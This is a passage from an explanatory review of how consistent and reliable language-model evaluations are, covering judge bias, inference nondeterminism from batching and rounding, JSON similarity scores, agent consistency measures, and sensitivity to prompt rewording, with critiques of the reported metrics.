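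A judge model may give a high score to a response from its own model family because it is biased or because the response is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) distinguishes a judge's preference for its own responses from its preference for its family's responses, and both from real differences in quality. To tell these apart, researchers need an independent measure of quality, such as correctness on tasks with verifiable answers.

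SpecEval's three-way test is particularly exposed to this problem because each model judges itself. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both gave their own responses slightly higher scores on their own developer's specification. GPT-4.1 was the strictest judge and Gemini the most lenient. Google came last even with the most lenient judge, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain its low score. The order of Anthropic and OpenAI is less certain. When Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three judges instead, the scores changed little.

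A judge can give the same verdict every time and still have unreliable reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models judge 320 pieces of workplace writing, such as performance reviews. Each judge evaluated each text 90 times at temperature zero. Verdicts on the same question were more than 99 percent stable on average.

Shergadwala then grouped the judges' explanations by the evidence they cited and measured how many fell into the largest group. The table gives some of the results.

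| What the judge had to decide | Explanations in the largest group |
|---|---|
| Does the review contain a required phrase? | 99% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19% |

A judge checking a 200-word limit might count 185 words in a text on one run and 192 on another. At least one count is wrong, but both are under the limit, so the verdict is the same. The same error could change the verdict on a text closer to the limit. Shergadwala recommends using a program for word counts and anything else that code can check.

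Unstable explanations are less worrying when the question is about style, because a judge that cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in another may have found two good examples of action-oriented writing. The verdicts were very stable, but possibly because the judges answered yes by default instead of evaluating the texts. Testing them on texts that plainly broke each rule would help to settle this. The judges were also older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Many newer models can't run at temperature zero, so their verdicts may vary more.

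## What counts as consistent when the same request is repeated?

Random sampling can make any model, not just a judge model, respond differently to the same request. Even at temperature zero, rounding errors can change the response.

### How rounding changes a response

A model adds up long lists of numbers to work out the probability of each token. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

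*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, explains why the order of additions changes between runs. A server saves time by processing requests from many users together in a *batch*. The size of the batch affects how the server's chips split up each sum, so the same request can get slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

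Thinking Machines, an AI company, multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got the same result every time. This counted against what had been a common explanation for varying responses, that a chip's many processing cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server would also repeat its responses if it received exactly the same batch of requests twice, but users can't control which requests from other people are in the batch.

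A tiny change in the probabilities matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this in two runs. In the first, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent, but in the second, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent, so greedy decoding picked a different word. Each later token depends on the text so far, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the whole response can diverge from there.

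### How much do responses vary at temperature zero?

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models multiple-choice questions from eight tasks. They ran each question ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, then counted how often all ten responses had identical text and how often all ten gave the same answer. These are some of the results with worked examples in the prompt:

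| Model | Task | Same text all ten times | Same answer all ten times | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Funny edits of band and film names | 0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o | College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | College mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% | 38.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | College mathematics | 0% | 7.0% | 31.5% |

On the names task, GPT-4o nearly always chose the same answer but never produced identical text in all ten runs. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo was far more consistent than GPT-4o but far less accurate.

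The study also reports a gap of up to 70 points between the best and worst possible accuracy. Best possible accuracy counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, while worst possible accuracy counts it only if all ten did. The accuracy of actual runs differed by at most 15 points.

These models are long out of date, and they ran on servers that the researchers didn't control. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own chips without the usual speed optimisations, they got the same results every time. This fits the explanation that most of the variation comes from how servers handle requests.

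Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", both of which are true.

The differences aren't always so harmless. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across the 12 settings, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 points, and its response length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of the two models that did not reason first varied by less than 2 points. Longer responses have more places where two tokens can nearly tie. The test's small size also exaggerates the effect, because each of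 its 30 problems is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only 1 point.

As recently as November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* described a prompt at temperature zero giving different tokens depending on whether the server processed it alone or in a batch.

### Do the fixes work?

Servers can repeat responses exactly, at a cost in speed. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 responses about Feynman then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. (*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls this a throughput cost of 61.5 percent, but that is the increase in time. Throughput fell by 38 percent.)

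LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open program for running models, adopted the same approach. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, this cut the overhead to about 34 percent. *LLM-42* (2026) offers an alternative that slows only the requests that need exact repetition. The server generates tokens as usual, then verifies them and goes back to replace any that fail.

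Greater numerical precision also reduces variation. When Yuan and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared on AIME and fell to less than half a point on other tests. Rounding errors are much smaller with 32 bits, but they still occur, so responses can still differ.

None of these methods removes the randomness of sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the random draws repeatable, while changes to the server deal with the rounding. Repeating a response exactly at a temperature above zero requires both. Users of closed models usually can't do this, because only the company running the server can change it.

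Exact repetition is useful for finding software bugs and checking published results, but it can hide how close a model came to responding differently. On a fully repeatable server at temperature zero, a tester could run a prompt 1,000 times without discovering that two answers had nearly equal probabilities.

### Four kinds of agreement

Two runs can agree in one respect and differ in another. Suppose a shop's agent receives a request to cancel a €40 order. It has to look up the order and the refund policy, cancel the order, and return a JSON object with the refund as a number. Here are five possible runs:

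| Run | Actions, in order | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Order, policy, cancel | `{"status": "cancelled", "refund": 40}` | Pass |
| B | Order, policy, cancel | `{"refund": 40, "status": "cancelled"}` | Pass |
| C | Policy, order, cancel | `{"status": "cancelled", "refund": 40}` | Pass |
| D | Order, policy, cancel | `{"status": "cancelled", "refund": "40"}` | Fail: the refund is text |
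| E | Order, policy, cancel | `{"status": "cancelled", "refund": 35}` | Fail: the amount is wrong |

Runs A and B differ only in their text, since the order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning. A and C have identical text, but the agent took its actions in a different order. A and D contain the same information, yet one passes and the other fails. D and E get the same verdict for unrelated reasons, so they would count as consistent in a study that records only passes and failures.

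The right comparison depends on whether a person or a program will use the response. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), researchers ran 500 pairs of questions and texts 50 times each. The wording varied about 1 to 7 percent of the time, but a judge model rated more than 99 percent of the outputs equivalent. This is good enough for a person reading the answers, but Atil and colleagues point out that a program that parses the response may still fail if the format changes.

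Individual results can vary between runs even when the average is stable. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in each of three runs. Its success rate was close to 96 percent in every run, but it produced the same number of valid test cases each time for only 33 of the 43 requirements.

### Measuring how similar JSON responses are

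STED, a method from Amazon's cloud division, gives partial credit when two JSON responses are similar but not identical. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, describe how it works:

1. The software turns each response into a tree. Objects and lists become branching points, and individual values become leaves.
2. At each branching point, it pairs the branches of the two trees in the way that makes the total difference as small as possible. The order of fields and list items has no effect.
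3. It compares names and text by meaning, using numerical representations from a language model, and compares numbers exactly. The field names `user_name` and `userName` therefore count as equivalent.
4. It converts the total difference into a similarity between 0 and 1.
5. It averages the similarity over every pair of responses. Ten responses make 45 pairs.

The code page for Amazon Science's *STED and Consistency Scoring* has an example comparing two objects that describe a 30-year-old named John. One has the field `city` with the value "New York", and the other has `location` with "NYC". Their similarity is 0.865. If a model returned the first object twice and the second once, the three pairs of outputs would have similarities of 1, 0.865 and 0.865, for an average of 0.91.

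This tolerance suits a reader who cares about meaning, but a program that looks for a field called `city` won't find it in the second object. Wang and colleagues tested STED on altered JSON. Replacing every field name with an equivalent one lowered the similarity only to 0.856, while grouping fields into a new nested object lowered it to zero.

STED is also not very sensitive to wrong values. Objects whose values had changed in meaning had an average similarity of 0.954, compared with 0.981 for objects whose values had only been paraphrased. Missing items may cost little too. At each branching point, the similarity is

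1 − (d + 0.1 × u) ÷ m

where d is the total difference between the paired branches, u is the difference in the number of branches, and m is the larger number of branches. If d covers only the paired branches, as the notation suggests, a list that leaves out five of ten items still has a similarity of 0.95.

### A score that rewards equal disagreement

The paper also defines a score based on how much the similarities vary, rather than how high they are. It takes their standard deviation and divides it by the largest standard deviation possible, which gives σ̂. The score is then

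(1 ÷ (1 + 2σ̂))²⁰

This produces some strange results. In the table, the score uses the similarities of all available pairs.

| Responses | Average similarity | Spread-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical responses | 1 | 1 |
| Nine identical responses and one with a similarity of 0.9 to the rest | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Ten responses, with a similarity of 0.2 for every pair | 0.2 | 1 |
| Two responses with a similarity of 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
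| One response | No pairs to average | 1 |

Ten responses that all disagree equally get a perfect score, and ten that are almost identical score near zero. A single response scores 1 by definition, although it can't show consistency. The average is a much better measure of whether responses resemble each other.

Wang and colleagues used STED to compare six models on 75 samples. They ran each sample ten times at each of nine temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and the prompts included the schema.

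| Model | Overall score at 0.1 | Overall score at 0.9 | Average for structure | Average for content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.717 | 0.581 | 0.999 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.595 | 0.570 | 0.946 | 0.459 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.674 | 0.428 | 0.770 | 0.423 |
| Nova Pro | 0.438 | 0.401 | 0.728 | 0.340 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.527 | 0.361 | 0.734 | 0.336 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.334 | 0.829 | 0.289 |

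The paper calls both the average and the spread-based measure a "consistency score", but these figures are probably spread-based. Even JSON with changed meanings had an average similarity above 0.95 in the earlier test, so averages as low as 0.3 would be surprising. If the figures do measure spread, the table doesn't show how similar the responses were. The power of 20 also magnifies small differences. A score of 0.66 corresponds to a spread of about 1 percent of the maximum, and a score of 0.42 to about 2 percent.

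Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score at every temperature, but its score fell by 19 percent as the temperature rose, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 fell by only 4 percent. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most stable as the temperature rises.

The low content scores aren't necessarily a fault. According to Amazon Science, 50 of the project's 80 original samples come from quiz-writing tasks. A teacher who asks for a quiz ten times may well want different questions each time in the same format, which is roughly what Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have produced.

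### Do agents get the same result each time?

Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency of agents based on 15 models by running each task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline customer-service tasks. They left out the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them.

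Their measure of *outcome consistency* starts with the probability p that an agent succeeds at a task. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). The variance is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 turns it into a measure of consistency:

1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

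An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. At p = 0.9, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. The probability that two runs have the same result is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Doubling that and subtracting 1 also gives 0.64.

The study calculates this score for each task and averages the results. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 percent of their runs. One always succeeds at the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails the rest, so its outcome consistency is 1. The other has a 60 percent chance of success at every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.04. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that developers can find and deal with the tasks that cause failures if those tasks are always the same, but not if they vary from run to run.

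### Why five runs make agents look more consistent

Researchers have to estimate an agent's true probability of success from a limited number of runs, which makes the score too high on average. For example, an agent with a 0.9 probability of success that is run five times has a 59 percent chance of succeeding every time and getting a perfect score.

If K is the number of runs, the average score is

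(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) ÷ K

With p = 0.9, an agent should score 0.64, but with five runs it averages 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 5, or 0.712. The inflation is greatest for the least consistent agents. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 but averages 0.2.

Multiplying the score by K, subtracting 1, and dividing by K − 1 corrects the bias, turning 0.712 back into 0.64. Without this correction, scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable. In this study, every model had five runs per task, so the bias shouldn't change the models' order on average, though it shrinks the gaps between them by a fifth.

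An earlier version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper contained a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation, so anyone quoting the paper's figures should use the 2026 conference version.

### Similar actions in a different order

The study also compares the actions agents take to reach a result. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs, regardless of order. Another counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1.

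In the cancellation example, runs A and C use the same three actions, so they score 1 on the first measure. Turning "order, policy, cancel" into "policy, order, cancel" takes two replacements, so they score 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, on the second. Rabanser and colleagues found that real agents also tended to choose similar types of action in each run but vary the sequence. The sequence may not matter when an agent is just looking things up, but it matters a great deal if the agent sometimes cancels an order before checking the policy.

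Resource use also varied widely, especially on GAIA. For each resource, such as money or time, the researchers divide the standard deviation by the mean. They average these ratios and raise e to the negative of that average. If the standard deviation is half the mean for every resource, the score is e^−0.5, or 0.61.

### Has consistency improved?

Rabanser and colleagues studied models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but they found that consistency improved little. Outcome consistency remained low across all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs less alike.

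Part of this result also has a simpler explanation: a task with a success rate of 10 percent gets the same consistency score as one with a success rate of 90 percent. A model could improve from 10 to 90 percent on every task and its outcome consistency would stay at 0.64. Likewise, a small model can be consistent because it reliably fails. Flat consistency therefore doesn't mean that users are no better off. The number of tasks an agent completes in all five runs would give a clearer picture.

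Sampling settings may also have affected the trend. The researchers used temperature zero where they could, but users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran with the provider's default settings. Their results may include sampling variation that the other models' results don't, which could make newer models look less consistent. Even so, the study found that reasoning models were generally more reliable.

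Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that models will become reliable anyway as they become more capable. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. As long as agents sometimes fail, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. This seems right, but it also means that consistency scores become less informative on tests that models have nearly mastered.

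Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. The researchers accept this and suggest weighting each measure to suit the application, or leaving it out. They note that variety is useful in a brainstorming tool. An agent that tries different approaches may also cope better with unexpected obstacles, though its actions are harder to audit.

Variation is much less acceptable when it changes how people are treated. If an airline's AI agent approved the same refund request in three runs out of five, it would treat customers with identical claims differently. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) warn that such differences could count as deception or discrimination in many countries. The airline could still let the agent vary its wording, as long as the decision stays the same.

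### When a model keeps making the same mistake

Pinhanez and colleagues gave open models a general-knowledge test with four options per question. They asked each question ten times and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. Making a model more consistent can make its errors harder to notice.

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Questions answered consistently and wrongly | Consistent answers that were right |
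|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 53% | 10% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 11% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3 | 96% | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.0 | 87% | 10% | 88% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.3 | 99% | 29% | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 | 98% | 29% | 71% |

The two larger models were far more consistent than Llama-3-8B, but they also gave consistent wrong answers to more questions. Mixtral was consistent on nearly every question and wrong on 29 percent of them, so repeating the questions would have revealed almost none of its errors.

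For Llama and Qwen, agreement was better evidence of a correct answer at the higher temperature. This makes sense because a low temperature can turn a mild preference into near-certainty. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 raises the first answer's probability to about 0.94. This increases the chance that at least nine of ten answers match from 15 to about 90 percent, even though the model has no new information.

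Consistency can also mean that a model agrees with its own earlier work, and this kind has an even less welcome link to mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models for it in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer. The researchers then give the model the new question and check whether it chooses that option.

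Researchers compared the models' consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that gave more consistent answers also made more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for scores on a medical exam. A 0.1 increase in the consistency score was associated with about 12 percent higher odds of a mistake.

The pattern appears in a comparison of just ten models, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, being more consistent about a medical concept didn't predict more mistakes about it. The tests also compare a model's work with its later judgement of that work, so the result may not apply to repeated runs of the same request.

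Much of the association depended on one test, in which the model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could look consistent in such tests while also overlooking its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to do more to distinguish this tendency from a consistent understanding of the concept.

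## Does compliance survive small changes to the request?

Repeating a prompt shows how much a model's output varies by chance, but different people rarely send identical prompts. One user may ask for at least 400 words, another may word the same request differently, and a third may ask for 450. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++, an extension of IFEval, to test whether a model that follows a rule in one prompt also follows it in similar prompts.

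### One prompt and its relatives

A language model changed each IFEval prompt in three ways. Here are the versions of a prompt about sleep:

| Version | What the prompt asks for | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A blog post about sleeping well, "with at least 400 words" | At least 400 words |
| Rewording | A "blog-style article" on the same subject that "should be at least 400 words long" | At least 400 words |
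| Added rule | The original request, plus plain text with one blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words (the checker ignores the added rule) |
| Changed number | The original request, but "with around 450 words" | Around 450 words |

Some rules, such as a requirement to output JSON, have no number to change, so the researchers changed the task instead. Each test case has ten prompts, made up of the original and three variants of each kind.

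The main measure is *reliable@k*, the share of test cases in which a model succeeds on all k versions of a prompt. A model that passes nine of the ten prompts in a case gets no credit for that case under reliable@10. With k = 1, only the original prompt counts, so reliable@1 is the ordinary IFEval score.

Dong and colleagues ran 20 closed and 26 open models on all 541 cases, with strict scoring and greedy decoding by default. GPT-5-mini checked every new prompt against the code that would score it. In a trial, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts. The researchers also fixed some of IFEval's own faults, including a prompt that asked for the letter "o" at least six times while its checker required fewer than six.

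### How far do the scores fall?

The middle columns show how often a model passed the original prompt and all three variants of one kind.

| Model | Original | With rewordings | With added rules | With changed numbers or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 77.8% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

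GPT-5 had the best score on all ten prompts, and Qwen3-0.6B had the worst. The study's headline drop of up to 61.8 percent is relative to the model's original score. It comes from Qwen3-0.6B, which lost 35.8 points.

Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on all ten. The change in rank is less dramatic than it looks, because the models in second to eighth place were only about two points apart on all ten prompts. Still, two models that led Gemma by seven points on the original prompts led it by less than two on all ten, so a buyer who chose by the IFEval score would have overestimated their advantage.

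Model size doesn't fully explain the differences. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten prompts in 71.0 percent of cases, while Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size, did so in 57.1 percent. These results don't cover late-2026 models such as GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Is this just random variation?

To compare changed prompts with repeated ones, Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times at temperature 1 and calculated pass^10, the probability that all ten runs succeed.

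| Model | One run of the original | Ten runs of the original (pass^10) | Ten different prompts (reliable@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

All four models did worse on ten different prompts than on ten repeats, even though sampling added randomness to the repeats. Someone who tests a single wording many times will therefore tend to overestimate how reliably a model handles real users' requests.

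### What does the drop mean?

A score that requires passing all ten prompts will be lower than a score on one prompt unless the model fails on the same cases every time, so some of GPT-5's fall from 95.9 to 78.4 percent is expected. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9 percent chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten 66 percent of the time (0.959^10). It actually did so 78.4 percent of the time, so its failures cluster in particular cases. The clustering is even stronger for Qwen3-0.6B, which passed all ten prompts in 22.2 percent of cases, compared with the 0.4 percent expected if its failures were independent.

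Some kinds of rule account for more failures than others. Across six of the stronger models, all ten prompts passed in 96.0 percent of cases that required a title, but in only 38.7 percent of cases that required a response entirely in capital letters.

JSON was also difficult. GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in only 9 of the 17 JSON cases, although it passed 151 of the 170 prompts (88.8 percent). (The paper presents the 88.8 percent as accuracy on the original prompts, but no number of passes out of 17 gives that figure.) In the eight cases it failed, GPT-5 broke a rule on two or three of the ten prompts on average. A company whose customers send all ten prompts would therefore regularly see failures, even though each customer would usually get a compliant response.

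A model can behave consistently and still fail when the request changes. If it writes 700 words whether the prompt asks for "at least 400" or "around 450", it passes only the first check. An added rule can also make a response harder to plan, even when it is compatible with the original rule. Only the rewordings ask for the same thing, and GPT-5's score fell by 5.5 points on those, rather than 17.5.

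A pilot experiment gives clearer evidence that small changes in a number can cause real instability. The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer 48 prompts with every word limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many cases fail. Any text that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second, so the new limit can't have made the task harder.

Faulty prompts may also lower the scores. If 1 percent of the new prompts were impossible to satisfy, nearly 9 percent of the cases would contain at least one. Dong and colleagues correctly argue that GPT-5's score shows most cases are feasible. But even GPT-5 failed at least part of about a fifth of the cases, and people would have to read those to find out how many are flawed.

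### What makes models more reliable?

The most effective remedy was to generate several responses and have a program pick one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both beat Llama-3.3-70B's single-attempt score on all ten prompts. The gains levelled off at around 12 attempts. The method works well for a word limit, but it needs a reliable checker and doesn't make the model more consistent.

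Training helped when the examples were similar to the test. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of IFEval prompts, paired with responses that had passed the checks, and its reliable@10 rose from 34.8 to more than 45 percent. Training on general instructions lowered the score slightly. They removed only exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, so some of the gain may come from training on nearly identical prompts.

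More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Telling models to follow instructions carefully didn't improve their scores, and giving them a persona lowered reliable@10 by as much as 8.2 percent.

Researchers have also tried to predict which prompts a model will fail. They scored each method by how often it ranked a prompt the model obeys above one it doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Asking the model how confident it was scored 0.55 at best. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity before the model began to respond scored about 0.76, which is useful but far from dependable.

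*RAIN-Merging* (2026) describes how to combine a reasoning model with one trained to follow instructions. On 200 IFEval prompts with three paraphrases each, the combined model did slightly better on the paraphrases than on the originals, while the reasoning model alone did notably worse on them.

### The right label in broken JSON

Rewording a request can break the format of a response without changing the answer. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories. Each response had to be a JSON object with a category, a supporting phrase copied from the article, and a list of three shorter phrases. They worded the prompt four ways, with identical requirements, and ran each version three times at temperature 0.2.

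The table shows how often a response contained valid JSON, even if there was other text around it.

| Model | Original wording | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% |

With each rewording, Qwen chose the same category as under the original wording about 95 percent of the time. In one response to the first rewording, it gave the right category and suitable phrases but left out the square brackets around the list, which made the whole JSON object invalid. Chance can't explain the drop in valid JSON, since Qwen produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98.4 percent of articles under the original wording.

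No rewording was bad for every model. The third lowered Qwen's compliance but not Llama's, and the second gave Olmo its best result by far. A developer can't simply look for the clearest wording, because a prompt that works well with one model may fail with another. Responses were also limited to 150 tokens, so some wordings may have led to longer responses that were cut off before the closing brace.

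No model followed the instruction to return only JSON more than 15.4 percent of the time. Scoring by that strict standard would have made the effect of rewording look smaller in absolute terms. Qwen's score would have fallen from 13.6 to 4.1 percent with the first rewording, instead of from 98.6 to 31.2 percent.

### Is the model sensitive, or the scorer?

Earlier research on prompt wording mostly measured whether answers were correct. Sclar and colleagues varied details such as spacing and separators in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024). *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites that work as showing that accuracy could vary by up to 76 points. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi and colleagues, 2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model performed best, and called for tests with several prompts.

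Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, tested nine open models with ten prompts per question. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied across prompts by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model, even after excluding one prompt that lowered every model's score. But some of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and others didn't, so the variation isn't all due to wording.

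Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. A different prompt can lead a model to phrase a correct answer differently, and a rigid scorer then marks it wrong. Another common scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options instead of checking its written response.

Researchers tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared a judge model with other ways of scoring answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent when it was scored from probabilities. When the judge read its written answers, the standard deviation across templates was only half a percentage point. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across templates, raising their average correlation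 from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a judge wasn't necessary, because a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found the same kind of fault in their own scorer. They audited small open models with five prompt variants, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, that variant seemed to reduce the average accuracy of five models from 79.6 to 14.2 percent, worse than guessing. The scorer accepted an answer only if the response or its last line began with the right letter. When they searched the same responses for phrases such as "Final answer: B", accuracy rose to 75.5 percent, so the scorer had caused nearly all of the apparent drop.

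The scorer is only part of the explanation. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to a sample of 300 questions, each answered under all 12 templates. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. They present this as evidence of stability, but whether the model was right still depended on the wording for more than a quarter of the questions, and for nearly half of the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond.

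Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that putting the instruction before a short text, instead of next to the point where the model answers, lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points for all five models on two classification tasks. They did not trace these drops to the scoring rule, but it may have contributed here too, and rescoring the stored responses would show by how much. Moving the instruction made little difference on the reasoning questions.

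The same study offers little support for predicting a model's stability from its size. Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy varied across prompts by 3 points when it classified film reviews, but by 61 points when it classified news.

### When only the wording changes

Rejecting a right answer because of its format is a mistake when a test measures science knowledge, but it is the correct result when the test measures format compliance. A lenient judge would hide the compliance failure.

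Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, kept the scoring fixed and changed only how the prompt expressed a rule. They wrote 100 short tasks that required an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and a program counted the words in every response. These are the averages for 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Wording of the rule | Responses with exactly N words |
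|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

The fourth and sixth rows come from a second round of tests, in which the plain wording scored 49.2 percent, almost the same as in the first, so random variation can't explain the larger gaps. Polite openings such as "Here is" can't explain them either, because they appeared in fewer than 0.4 percent of the second round's responses.

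Five annotators all agreed that "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" require the same length, yet models complied 12 points less often with the second. Few people would write "Use no word count except 8", so the bottom row is weak evidence about ordinary use. The gap of about ten points between "exactly" and "do not use more or fewer than" is more relevant, because both are natural ways to state the rule.

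Scores can also drop when neither wording is negative. In a separate comparison, nine models scored 54.9 percent with "Answer using exactly N words" and 36.7 percent with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7 to 35.7 percent between the two, but scored 83.0 percent with the "avoid" wording that lowered most other models' scores.

Such differences can change a ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain wording and fifth with "Use no word count except N". Twenty-four percent of model pairs switched order between those two wordings.

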